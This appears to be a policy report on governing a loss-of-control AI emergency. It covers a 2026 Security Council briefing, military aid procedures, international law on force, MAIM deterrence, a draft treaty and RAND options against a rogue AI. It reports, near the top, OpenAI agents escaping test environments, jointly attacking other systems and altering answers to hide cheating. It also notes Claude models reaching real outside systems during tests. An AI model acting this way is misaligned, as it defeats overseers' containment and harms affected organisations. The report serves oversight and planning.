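Altman spoke in the chamber, while Amodei and Delangue joined by video. Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, spoke first. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his description of AI agents that had got out of the environments meant to hold them, attacked other systems together and altered their answers so that nobody would notice they had cheated. He told members that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". He called the dangers "real and imminent", having asked the Council a year earlier to plan for a loss of control even if the probability was small.

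Bengio asked for a licensing system for frontier AI, under which a developer would need official permission to build or release a powerful model. In an emergency, a government could then suspend a licence at once, without having to stretch export law as Washington did in June. But the Council does not issue licences itself, so it would have to persuade or oblige states to pass licensing laws. The American executive order of June 2026 says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

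Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the other requests. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats that no country could contain alone.

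Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. OpenAI had not met this demanding standard when it restarted its tests in July. Altman also asked for common ways to measure what models can do, fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and engineers could share new vulnerabilities.

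Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States have already banned these weapons, so the agreement would add most if it required developers to test whether their models can help develop them and withhold those that can. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, and ways to verify that countries keep their commitments.

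Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been the victim, wanted developers to be required to share full agent traces, the complete records of what an agent did. Investigators can learn a lot from such records: in its timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. Delangue argued that the biggest danger is an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He also warned against frightening stories that treat AI as if it were a person.

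All four briefers therefore wanted better reporting of incidents, though they disagreed about who should see the reports. Altman's secure channels would limit knowledge of a new weakness to people who can fix it. Delangue's traces would let any engineer look for the same pattern, including engineers in countries that nobody had thought to warn, but attackers could also learn from them how the agents got out. Governments could share network addresses and signs of an attack immediately, and full traces once the affected companies had fixed the weakness.

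The companies had an interest in what they recommended. Hugging Face hosts openly available models and would gain from rules that favour openness, while OpenAI and Anthropic could afford testing requirements that smaller rivals might struggle with. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but replied that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He was also the least willing to accept the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down if they chose.

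### Where the permanent members stood

Barrot said developers should build new capabilities only as fast as people can understand, evaluate and control the risks. He wanted states to write common rules at the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he compared AI with the atom, which the international community also had to regulate.

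Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company leaders, saying, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and that companies are open about it, and to guard better against accidents. He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. A year earlier, the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) had instead emphasised "resilience", which meant learning to use the tools and fitting them safely into society.

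China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as support for shared global governance.

The United States took the opposite position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology. Kratsios had already rejected central international control of AI at the 2025 debate, so the summer's accidents had not changed the American position on this point.

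Russia also opposed outside control, but for a different reason. Its deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide how, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. That would give companies no formal role in the dialogue, although OpenAI was the only party that could explain the July attack.

In the published accounts, no permanent member opposed governments warning each other about incidents. The United States objected to new structures, and two days later it agreed with China on a channel for such warnings. All five permanent members might therefore have accepted a short statement urging states to share technical signs of an AI attack. Any objection would probably have been about details, such as whether the statement mentioned the UN's scientific panel.

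### What came out of it

The meeting does not appear to have produced a text, a mandate or a date for a follow-up. Neither the news coverage nor Barrot's essay mentions any of these. Barrot describes the meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that will take time but is "irreversible". He is not a neutral judge of his own initiative, and his claim that it is irreversible is so far mostly a hope.

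The Council can agree on language about technology when it has time to negotiate. On 11 September it was due to adopt its first statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) says the talks had been tense, partly because of new language on technology. But terrorism is an easier subject than AI, because every permanent member opposes it and none has to defend its own companies. France also left little time to negotiate a text on AI, since the meeting came nine days after the first announcement.

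The one practical development since then is an informal group of experts within the Council, which began meeting on 18 November to discuss technology and security, according to the 24 November edition of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Nothing published links the group to the September briefing. The group could be useful in an emergency, because the diplomats who attend will at least know one another and some of the vocabulary. It would be more useful if they agreed on whom to call for technical advice.

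The debate on 24 November covered technology and war more generally. Guterres told members they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and said that "killer robots" must have no place in the future. The debate does not appear to have produced a decision on AI either.

### Ten weeks after the attack

The September briefing took place 72 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and 56 days after OpenAI shut down the last known copy of the models, so it could not have changed the outcome of the attack. The Council might have had more influence if it had met earlier, and any member could have requested an earlier meeting.

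| Possible date | What governments could have known | What the Council could still have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement | An unidentified AI agent had attacked the company | It could have urged other countries to look for the same signs, but nobody knew whose model to stop |
| 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement | OpenAI's models were responsible | It could have pressed for the remaining copies to be shut down and for a full list of victims |
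| 27 August, the day after OpenAI's technical report | How the agents had escaped and what they had done | It could have asked other developers to check for the same weaknesses |
| 23 September, when the Council met | All of this, plus the UN panel's analysis and several related incidents | It could have looked for undiscovered victims and prepared for the next incident |

A meeting on 22 July would probably have been the most valuable. In 2024 the Council met within a day of Lebanon's letter about exploding pagers, so it could have met that quickly. OpenAI still had a copy of the models for another week, and the world did not know how many organisations its agents had entered. But members could only have asked questions and applied pressure, because the United States could veto an order. A public question from France or Britain might still have produced an answer sooner than a private one.

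By its meeting on 23 September, the Council had ample information from the published findings of OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers, and from the brief the UN panel had released two days earlier. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software for programmers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude reached real outside systems during tests. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion into his country's health database on the day of the meeting.

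The intrusion in Australia had happened in June, so other governments might also have had victims they did not know about. With Altman in the chamber, a Council member could have asked him to list every country whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered and to set a date for telling their governments. Members could also have asked Amodei for the same list. None of this would have needed a vote, and it would have given governments something to act on after the meeting.

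The Council could also have prepared for the next emergency, for example by asking the Secretary-General to report within a month on a list of national contacts for AI incidents. A formal request would have needed members' agreement, but the American objection to global governance would have been harder to apply to a contact list, because it would not limit what any company may build.

### The five gaps

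The September meeting illustrates some of the weaknesses in the Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the paper subtitled *Aware but Unwired*. It argues that the Council was designed for conflicts in which members can identify who did what. AI makes that harder because it involves private companies, systems that outsiders cannot easily observe and infrastructure that hides responsibility. The paper lists five gaps:

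1. **Expertise.** The Council has no regular access to technical advice on AI. In September it heard excellent witnesses, but three of the four ran companies with a stake in the outcome.
2. **Country files.** The Council does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular conflicts. Ukraine is an obvious example. Borenstein and Peltz quote Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor at the University of Michigan, who said that a drone had made its own decision to hit a target in August and killed three Ukrainians.
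3. **Attribution.** Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved. For the Hugging Face attack, the Council had to rely on companies to identify themselves.
4. **Threats to the peace.** Members have not worked out when an AI danger would meet the test in Article 39 of the Charter.
5. **The Council's own work.** It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for conflict prevention, mediation, peacekeeping and monitoring sanctions.

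The first and third gaps matter most in an AI emergency, because members cannot choose a sensible measure until they know what is happening and whose system is causing it. Filling the fifth gap would improve the Council's ordinary work but would do little to help it deal with a runaway model.

Because the permanent members do not agree on creating a new committee or agenda item, the Center recommends that the Council adapt what it already has. The Council could hold regular briefings on AI, include AI risks in reports on particular countries, have its expert panels look for violations that involve technology, and clarify how Article 39 applies. The Center concludes that the Council has most of the tools it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them.

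This is politically realistic, but the easiest reforms are not the ones most needed in an emergency. The Center expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist any regulation of it, and suggests starting with the use of AI in prevention and peacekeeping because fewer governments object. The informal dialogue of 2 September took this approach. Regular briefings would be a better starting point for emergency planning. If an engineer from the UN's scientific panel briefed the Council every three months, members would be used to hearing from that person and have less reason to argue about an invitation during a crisis.

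### Whether debates build norms or replace action

The Center also argues that the debates have value even when they lead to no action. Customary international law develops from what states do and from their belief that the law requires it. When governments repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, the General Assembly and UN reports, they add to the evidence for both. The idea becomes harder to reject in public and may eventually enter a treaty. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has observed governments paying more attention to military AI since 2023, including in the Council, after years of concentrating on autonomous weapons.

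The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, was more sceptical after the 2025 debate. It pointed out that technology now changes faster than diplomats can agree, and that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, took a middle view in September, saying that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of discussions on AI but was still involved in them.

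The campaign against autonomous weapons is the best test so far, and it supports the sceptics. Guterres used the Council's first AI meeting in 2023 to call for a binding treaty by 2026, and he repeated the call in 2025. In November 2026 around 100 countries, a majority of the world's governments or close to it, pushed in Geneva to begin negotiating such a treaty and failed. Three years of repeated calls had not won over the governments whose consent the process required. Repetition can also work against a norm. A state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it, so each American or Russian refusal adds to that country's record of objection.

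The debates may have done more for incident reporting. In September, three chief executives and the co-chair of the UN panel asked for it at the same meeting, and two months later Britain made quick reporting an aim of its planned G20 agreement. The debates' influence is hard to prove, since the summer's accidents would have pushed governments toward reporting anyway. The US–China channel is even weaker evidence of that influence, because the two governments had been discussing it before the Council met.

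Norms of this kind take years to affect behaviour, and an AI emergency may last days. A Council debate can support these norms and also end with a small task. If members cannot agree on a statement, the country that called the meeting can publish its own summary, which nobody can veto. France could have used such a summary to record what the companies had promised to disclose and by when, and to list the governments willing to name a contact for AI incidents.

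## Military support: who asks for it and who commands it

Hospitals, power companies and cloud providers could run out of engineers, generators or guards before an AI emergency is over, and armed forces have reserves of all three. In the United States and Britain, a civilian authority asks for specific help, a defence minister or official approves it, and military officers command the troops who provide it. This arrangement becomes harder when the troops are foreign, and harder still when the AI system is running in a country that does not want them there.

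### What the armed forces might do

| Task | What troops could do | Likely requester in the United States | Likely requester in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Help find and remove AI agents from hospital or power company networks | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, or a governor for the state's own National Guard | The department responsible for the organisation under attack |
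| Logistics | Deliver fuel, food and medicine while ordering and payment systems are down | The Federal Emergency Management Agency, usually after a governor asks it for help | The department leading the response |
| Guarding or isolating a data centre | Control the gates and protect engineers who are disconnecting equipment | A governor or the Justice Department | The Home Office, on behalf of the police |
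| Restoring communications | Set up radios and satellite links | The Federal Emergency Management Agency or CISA | The department responsible for telecoms |

The military can help with cyber defence, as it did in St Paul, Minnesota, in July 2025. A cyberattack was more than the city and its contractors could handle, so the city asked for help and Governor Tim Walz activated the Minnesota National Guard's cyber specialists. Logistics is more familiar work for the military. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes the armed forces supplying food, water, fuel, power and medical support after three hurricanes and a series of California wildfires in 2017.

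The owner's engineers are better placed than soldiers to isolate a data centre, because they know which cables to pull, and a mistake could disconnect a hospital whose systems run in the same building. Soldiers would help if the engineers could not get there safely. If the owner refused to disconnect anything, the government would need a legal order whether or not it sent soldiers.

### Asking for troops in the United States

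The Department of Defense directive *Defense Support of Civil Authorities* (2010, amended 2018) sets the main American rules for military support. A civilian authority normally has to ask for help in writing and promise to repay the cost. An AI company would usually need a government agency to make the request on its behalf.

The department evaluates each request on six points. The answers below are for an imaginary request from CISA for 60 military cyber specialists to clear AI agents from hospital networks in Ohio.

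| Test | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Does the law allow it? | Yes, if the hospitals agree |
| Lethality | Might troops use lethal force, or face it? | No |
| Risk | Could troops be in danger? | Very little |
| Cost | Who pays, and what does it do to the defence budget? | CISA, which would have to find the money |
| Appropriateness | Is helping in the department's interest? | Yes, especially if the agents could attack military bases next |
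| Readiness | Can the forces still do their main job? | Doubtful, if the same agents are attacking military networks |

Readiness would probably be the hardest test to pass. Unlike a flood in Ohio, a runaway agent might threaten the Pentagon's own computers, and the specialists the hospitals need are the ones who defend those computers.

The defense secretary or a delegated official approves most requests for military support. Only the secretary can approve some of the most sensitive requests, including most of those for responding to chemical, biological or nuclear incidents and those that could involve lethal force. The president can also order support directly. Federal troops remain under federal military command throughout, so a governor or a CISA official can tell them what needs doing but cannot give them orders. A governor commands the state's National Guard unless the president takes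 it into federal service.

To save lives, a local commander can respond to a civilian request immediately, even one made by telephone, if conditions are serious and there is no time to get approval. The commander must tell headquarters at once and reassess the need within 72 hours. After an AI attack on the power grid, for example, an army base could send generators to a nearby hospital the same day. But this authority does not let soldiers compel civilians to do anything, so the commander could not order a data centre to shut down.

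The directive also excludes help from the department's intelligence agencies, which follow separate rules. These agencies include the National Security Agency, so an urgent request for hacking expertise sent through the ordinary route might not reach the right people.

### When soldiers can enforce the law

Zdatny's *Notes on Posse Comitatus Act* (2026), a summary for Vermont's legislature, explains that the act bars federal troops from civilian law enforcement unless the law expressly allows it. Soldiers could therefore repair a hospital's network but not search a data centre for evidence or arrest its staff. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* adds that the restriction rarely applies to the National Guard, because Guard members usually report to a governor. A governor who wants troops to guard a data centre and detain intruders should therefore use the Guard, if state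 law permits it.

The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It allows the president to send troops to suppress an insurrection at a state's request. The president can also act without the state's consent, to enforce federal law or put down a rebellion against federal authority. A runaway computer program would not obviously meet either condition. Before using troops, the president must also order the insurgents by proclamation to disperse, and such an order makes no sense for software. The act would fit better if people were rioting because banks and food deliveries had stopped.

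The Insurrection Act's terms are vague enough for a president to stretch them. States United's *Sharing the Facts About the Insurrection Act* recounts that President Trump threatened to invoke it in Minnesota in January 2026, during protests over immigration enforcement, although state and local leaders said no emergency justified it.

Presidents also claim a separate power to protect federal property, staff and functions. Panellists in Brookings' *Domestic deployments after Trump v. Illinois*, a discussion of a Supreme Court case about sending the National Guard to Chicago, thought the administration had stretched the word "function" well beyond its usual meaning. Many federal agencies now depend on commercial AI, so a president could call almost any large data centre part of a federal function. The president might then send troops to keep a model running against its developer's wishes.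 Congress could prevent this by stating that soldiers may protect a data centre but may not decide what its computers do.

### Military aid in Britain

Britain calls this support military aid to the civil authorities. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Operations* (2022) defines it as the use of defence resources inside the country at the request of a government department or civil authority, with a defence minister's approval. The minister can give that approval before an event, so ministers could agree now on what the forces would do in an AI emergency.

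A department asking for military help has to show that it has a clear task and has ruled out other options, such as commercial contractors. It must also lack the necessary capability or be unable to provide enough of it in time. Under NHS England's *Guidance for the NHS in England on requesting military aid*, for example, the health service first tries to manage by itself and then looks for private help. If that fails, ministers in both the health and defence departments normally have to authorise the request for military aid. The military may charge for its help unless there is an immediate threat to life.

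Getting approval from two departments could take hours. But according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Headquarters Standing Joint Command United Kingdom*, a department does not need to make a separate ministerial request if ministers agree on the aid in COBR and a defence minister is there to accept it. COBR would almost certainly meet in an AI emergency, so its organisers should make sure a defence minister attends the first meeting.

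The troops stay within the military chain of command, while the civil authority remains responsible for the overall response. The civil authority releases the troops when the task is finished, and defence ministers can withdraw them sooner. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, nearly 1,000 soldiers took over guard duties at important sites so that armed police could patrol elsewhere. The prime minister, Theresa May, said that the police would be in command. The soldiers began leaving within a week, once the threat level had fallen. This arrangement is a good model for guarding a data centre, because the police still deal with the public.

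### Who commands an international force

The UN's founders expected the Security Council to have its own forces. Under Article 43 of the Charter, member states were to sign agreements promising it troops and facilities. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would give those forces strategic direction. In the late 1940s, the committee could not agree on how large the forces should be or where to base them, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. The committee still meets but does not command any forces.

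| Arrangement | Who authorises or asks for it | Who commands the troops | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43 force | The Council | Commanders under the committee's strategic direction, in theory | The Council, in theory |
| Authorised coalition | The Council | The participating states | Those states, or the Council if it can agree |
| UN peacekeepers | The Council, normally with the host country's consent | The UN for daily operations | The Council, though each government can take its own troops home |
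| Foreign disaster relief | The affected country asks or consents | Each force's own officers, with civilians directing the relief | The affected country or the one that sent the troops |

The UN Security Council authorises coalitions when it wants states to use force. In November 1990 it allowed states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to end Iraq's occupation. An American general commanded most of the coalition, and the Council asked only for regular reports. In March 2011 it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO took command. Russia and China later complained that NATO had gone beyond protecting civilians by helping to overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

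A UN Security Council resolution allowing states to disable a data centre should name the building, rule out other targets and expire after a few days. If the resolution had no end date, a permanent member in the coalition could veto any later resolution to stop the operation.

Peacekeepers are under closer UN control. Governments lend their troops to the Secretary-General, whose force commander can give them tasks within the mission's mandate and area. The governments still pay and discipline the troops and can recall them. In August 2014 the Philippines ordered more than 100 of its soldiers home from the UN force in Liberia because of Ebola. Peacekeepers usually take months to arrive, so they would be useful in an AI emergency mainly where a mission already existed. They could escort engineers or guard a telephone exchange, but few of them could remove an AI agent from a network.

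The Oslo Guidelines, which governments and aid organisations first agreed in 1994, cover foreign military help in peacetime disasters, including technological ones. They are not legally binding, and they treat military help as a last resort, for an urgent need that no comparable civilian resource can meet. The affected country must ask for the help or agree to it. Foreign soldiers stay under their own officers, but the relief operation remains civilian. The help should come with a plan for civilians to take over.

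These rules suit trucks and aircraft better than cyber teams. A foreign military engineer who repairs a hospital network also learns its weaknesses and perhaps its passwords, so a country should first ask private cybersecurity companies and other governments' AI institutes for help. If only a foreign military has the necessary skills, the hospital's staff could control the network's accounts and watch the engineers work.

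### The Ebola deployments of 2014

The response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa followed this division of authority. Liberia and Sierra Leone asked for foreign help, and the United States sent troops to Liberia while Britain sent troops to Sierra Leone.

| | United States in Liberia | Britain in Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | About 2,800 at the peak | About 750, announced in October 2014 |
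| Military command | The president, the defense secretary, Africa Command, then a general in Monrovia | Defence ministers, the military's headquarters for overseas operations, then a brigadier in Freetown |
| Civilian lead | The US Agency for International Development (USAID) | The Department for International Development |
| Main tasks | Building treatment units, running laboratories, training health workers | Building treatment centres, training health workers, treating infected medical staff |

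During the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, the Liberian government and USAID decided what the response needed. USAID's disaster team checked requests for military help before passing them to the American general, who decided which soldiers to use. The UN's Ebola mission coordinated with the Americans but did not command them. American troops were not assigned to care directly for Ebola patients, which reduced the troops' risk and made their task easy to explain.

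The chain of command was clear, but much of the help came late. President Barack Obama announced the deployment on 16 September, and the first American-built treatment unit opened in November, when new cases in Liberia were already falling. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that the 11 units the US military built had treated a total of only 28 Ebola patients. The laboratories and training were probably more useful. In a software emergency, even the right help would be useless if it came two months late, so governments would have to choose and vet the specialists beforehand.

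Using soldiers to control the public can be dangerous. On 20 August 2014, Liberian troops fired during protests against a quarantine in West Point, a crowded part of Monrovia. A 15-year-old boy died, and the government lifted the quarantine ten days later. If an AI emergency closed banks or emptied shops, troops would probably do more to keep order by delivering food than by guarding the streets.

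The Trump administration closed USAID in July 2025 and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department, which would now have to supply both the civilian leadership and the experienced staff.

### What an oversight body should put in a request

An AI oversight body has no troops, and in most countries it could not ask for them directly. But it could write the technical part of a minister's request, because the minister may not know which computers to disconnect or what else depends on them. Such a request might be needed, for example, if a runaway agent were operating in a data centre and rioting had kept the engineers away.

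| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Bring 12 engineers to the site and protect them while they disconnect hall 3 from outside networks |
| Limits | Keep the power on, because halls 1 and 2 serve two hospitals; soldiers do not operate computers, copy data or make arrests |
| Duration | 48 hours, unless the minister renews the mission in writing |
| Reporting | Report to the minister and the oversight body every six hours, and immediately if either hospital loses service |
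| Completion | Leave once the oversight body has found no outside connections from hall 3 for 12 hours |

The request should state the intended result and leave the method to the officer in charge, who knows more about moving people through a riot. Before setting out, the officer should explain the plan to the engineers, since a soldier might otherwise cut the power, thinking it the safest option. Only the minister should be able to widen the task. If the troops find a second infected building, they should report it and wait for a new request unless lives are in immediate danger.

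An international body could draft the same kind of request, but only the affected country could submit it or accept the help. The body would have its main influence afterwards, when it could publish the request alongside an account of what the troops did.

### Force against a system in another country

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. A government could still send troops into another country with that country's consent or the UN Security Council's authorisation. Otherwise, it would have to rely on self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs" and lasts until the Council has taken the necessary measures. The defence must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Council immediately.

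Most AI incidents would not qualify as armed attacks. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) distinguishes armed attacks from less serious uses of force by their scale and effects. Many governments accept that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it did as much harm as bombs or missiles. An agent that shut down a country's hospitals and caused many deaths might meet that standard, but the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would fall far short of it.

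In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the ICJ required the state claiming self-defence to prove who had attacked it. This would be difficult if an AI agent from an American company attacked Kenya through hacked servers in Brazil. Even if Kenya traced every connection, Brazil would not have attacked anyone, and the American government might not have either.

The United States and some other governments believe they can use force against an armed group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Other governments reject this view, and nobody has established whether it would apply to software. Even if it did, the victim would rarely need to use force before asking the other country to shut down the servers, and a telephone call and a list of network addresses would often be enough.

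An attack on a system that might become dangerous later is even harder to justify. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would otherwise build a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Governments have attacked nuclear sites since then, most notably in Iran in 2025, but this does not show that the attacks were lawful.

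Under international law, a state can also plead necessity, a narrower defence that applies when breaking an obligation is the only way to prevent a grave and imminent danger. It does not require anybody to be at fault, so it suits a runaway agent better than self-defence does. It cannot excuse the use of force, but it might excuse a brief intrusion that deleted the agent and damaged nothing. Police have already dealt with ordinary malware in a similar way. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of the criminal network Emotet, and German police later arranged for the malware to remove itself from infected computers around the world. Cooperation like this would be a better first choice than a military operation, as long as the countries with the main servers agreed.

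### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want states to be ready to disable a rival's AI project before it becomes an emergency. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a system of deterrence with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Their system, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concerns superintelligence, which is AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

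The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Rival states know this, and will watch each other's AI projects closely.
3. If one state comes close, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps later with attacks on data centres.
4. Each state expects this, so none of them makes an all-out attempt.

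In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage is feasible because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, and most laboratories have poor security. They would tie the threat of sabotage mainly to "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They see the threat as self-defence, since a bid for total dominance is itself coercive.

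This is a weak legal argument. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the country training it hopes to dominate others. Article 2(4) also covers threats, and the ICJ advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. Secret sabotage would also be hard to defend, because Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. Cyber operations that fall short of force might not break these rules, though a government could still object that they violated its sovereignty.

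The practical objections are at least as serious. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that China or the United States could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, especially since there is no obvious point at which to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a similar criticism. Mazarr warns that each side might watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. In his view, nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's forces first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first.

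Another dispute is whether anyone could get far enough ahead to justify an attack. Two critics of the proposal, Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*) and Delaney (*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*), say that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this point and reply that fully automated research could turn a small lead into a very large one.

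Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want states to discuss their limits, agree on escalation steps and gradually replace spying with inspections. They do not think the limits must be precise, since vague American threats of retaliation seem to have discouraged attacks on the power grid. But a rival may not be able to tell when AI research has become fully automated, whereas an attack on a power grid is easy to recognise.

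MAIM could also make accidents harder to manage. A government that lost control of a model might not tell its rival, because MAIM treats loss of control as grounds for sabotage. Sabotage that looked like a malfunction would make every real malfunction suspicious. If a Chinese model failed and disrupted a port, Beijing would have to consider whether the United States had caused the failure, and it would be less likely to believe an American denial if Washington had publicly adopted a policy of sabotage.

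Mazarr would have the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would combine this with good intelligence, continued investment and stronger defences across society. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours making the AI industry more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down. These plans would help more in an emergency, because a hospital that can work without its network is safer whoever caused the attack. They depend partly on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually, since resilience might not be enough if it came suddenly.

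### The draft treaty's enforcement terms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would allow force under written rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold for California's SB 53.

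If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's executive council, initially just the United States and China, could order an inspection, and the accused state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council could also demand more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres.

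A state could also take such actions without the council's recommendation, on these terms:

- It must have credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty.
- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.
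- It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, at the start or as soon as security allows.
- It must stop once the threat has ended, and cannot annex territory or change a government.
- The executive council reviews the action afterwards.

Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

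These terms are clearer than MAIM's, and governments could use some of them in other agreements. A public statement of targets and conditions for stopping would have been useful in Libya, for example. But the draft's inspection rules have a serious weakness, because the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. A rival would then have fewer peaceful ways to check its suspicions, and the treaty would still let it attack on its own judgement.

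The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and says self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Its precedents include the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes, which are better evidence of what powerful states have done than of what the law allows. A treaty cannot bind countries that have not joined it, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would not have agreed to tolerate an attack on its data centre.

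Under the draft, states should limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This wording is too loose for data centres, which may also run hospital records and payment systems. Under the laws of war, a data centre is a civilian building unless its use gives the enemy a military advantage, and even then the expected harm to civilians cannot be excessive. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for the agreement, so its terms on force are most useful for now as questions that any government should have to answer before it attacks a data centre.

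### If a rogue AI had spread worldwide

Attacking one data centre would do little against a system with copies in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary RAND study, considers three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice. It assumes a threat so severe that leaders would accept enormous damage to stop it.

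| Measure | Likely cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics on the ground | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings protect equipment, and nobody can predict the effect without trying it |
| Shutting down the global internet | Severe disruption to essential services | The network has no single switch and can route around damage |
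| Releasing AI tools to crowd out or delete the rogue system | The tools might themselves escape control | Tools with strict enough limits might be too weak |

The nuclear option is the worst of the three. Vermeer roughly estimates that it could take about 150 explosions to affect a tenth of the world's land, and other nuclear powers might mistake the first ones for an attack. People would also lose equipment they needed to fight the AI, and the AI might have backups. Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites around the world, and the shutdown would only contain the AI.

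Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, but calls them highly speculative. These tools could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to take computers from people trying to defend them. The July attack on Hugging Face made the idea look more realistic but also more dangerous, because a government that released AI agents might lose track of them, as OpenAI did.

The study does not cover more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or separating networks, so it does not show that they would fail. Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most and that governments should plan together before a crisis so each can act quickly in its own territory. Armed forces could help with fairly ordinary work. If 20 countries each had to disconnect a few buildings on the same day, they would need soldiers to carry engineers, fuel and radios there, and hospitals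 would need generators before anyone cut the power.
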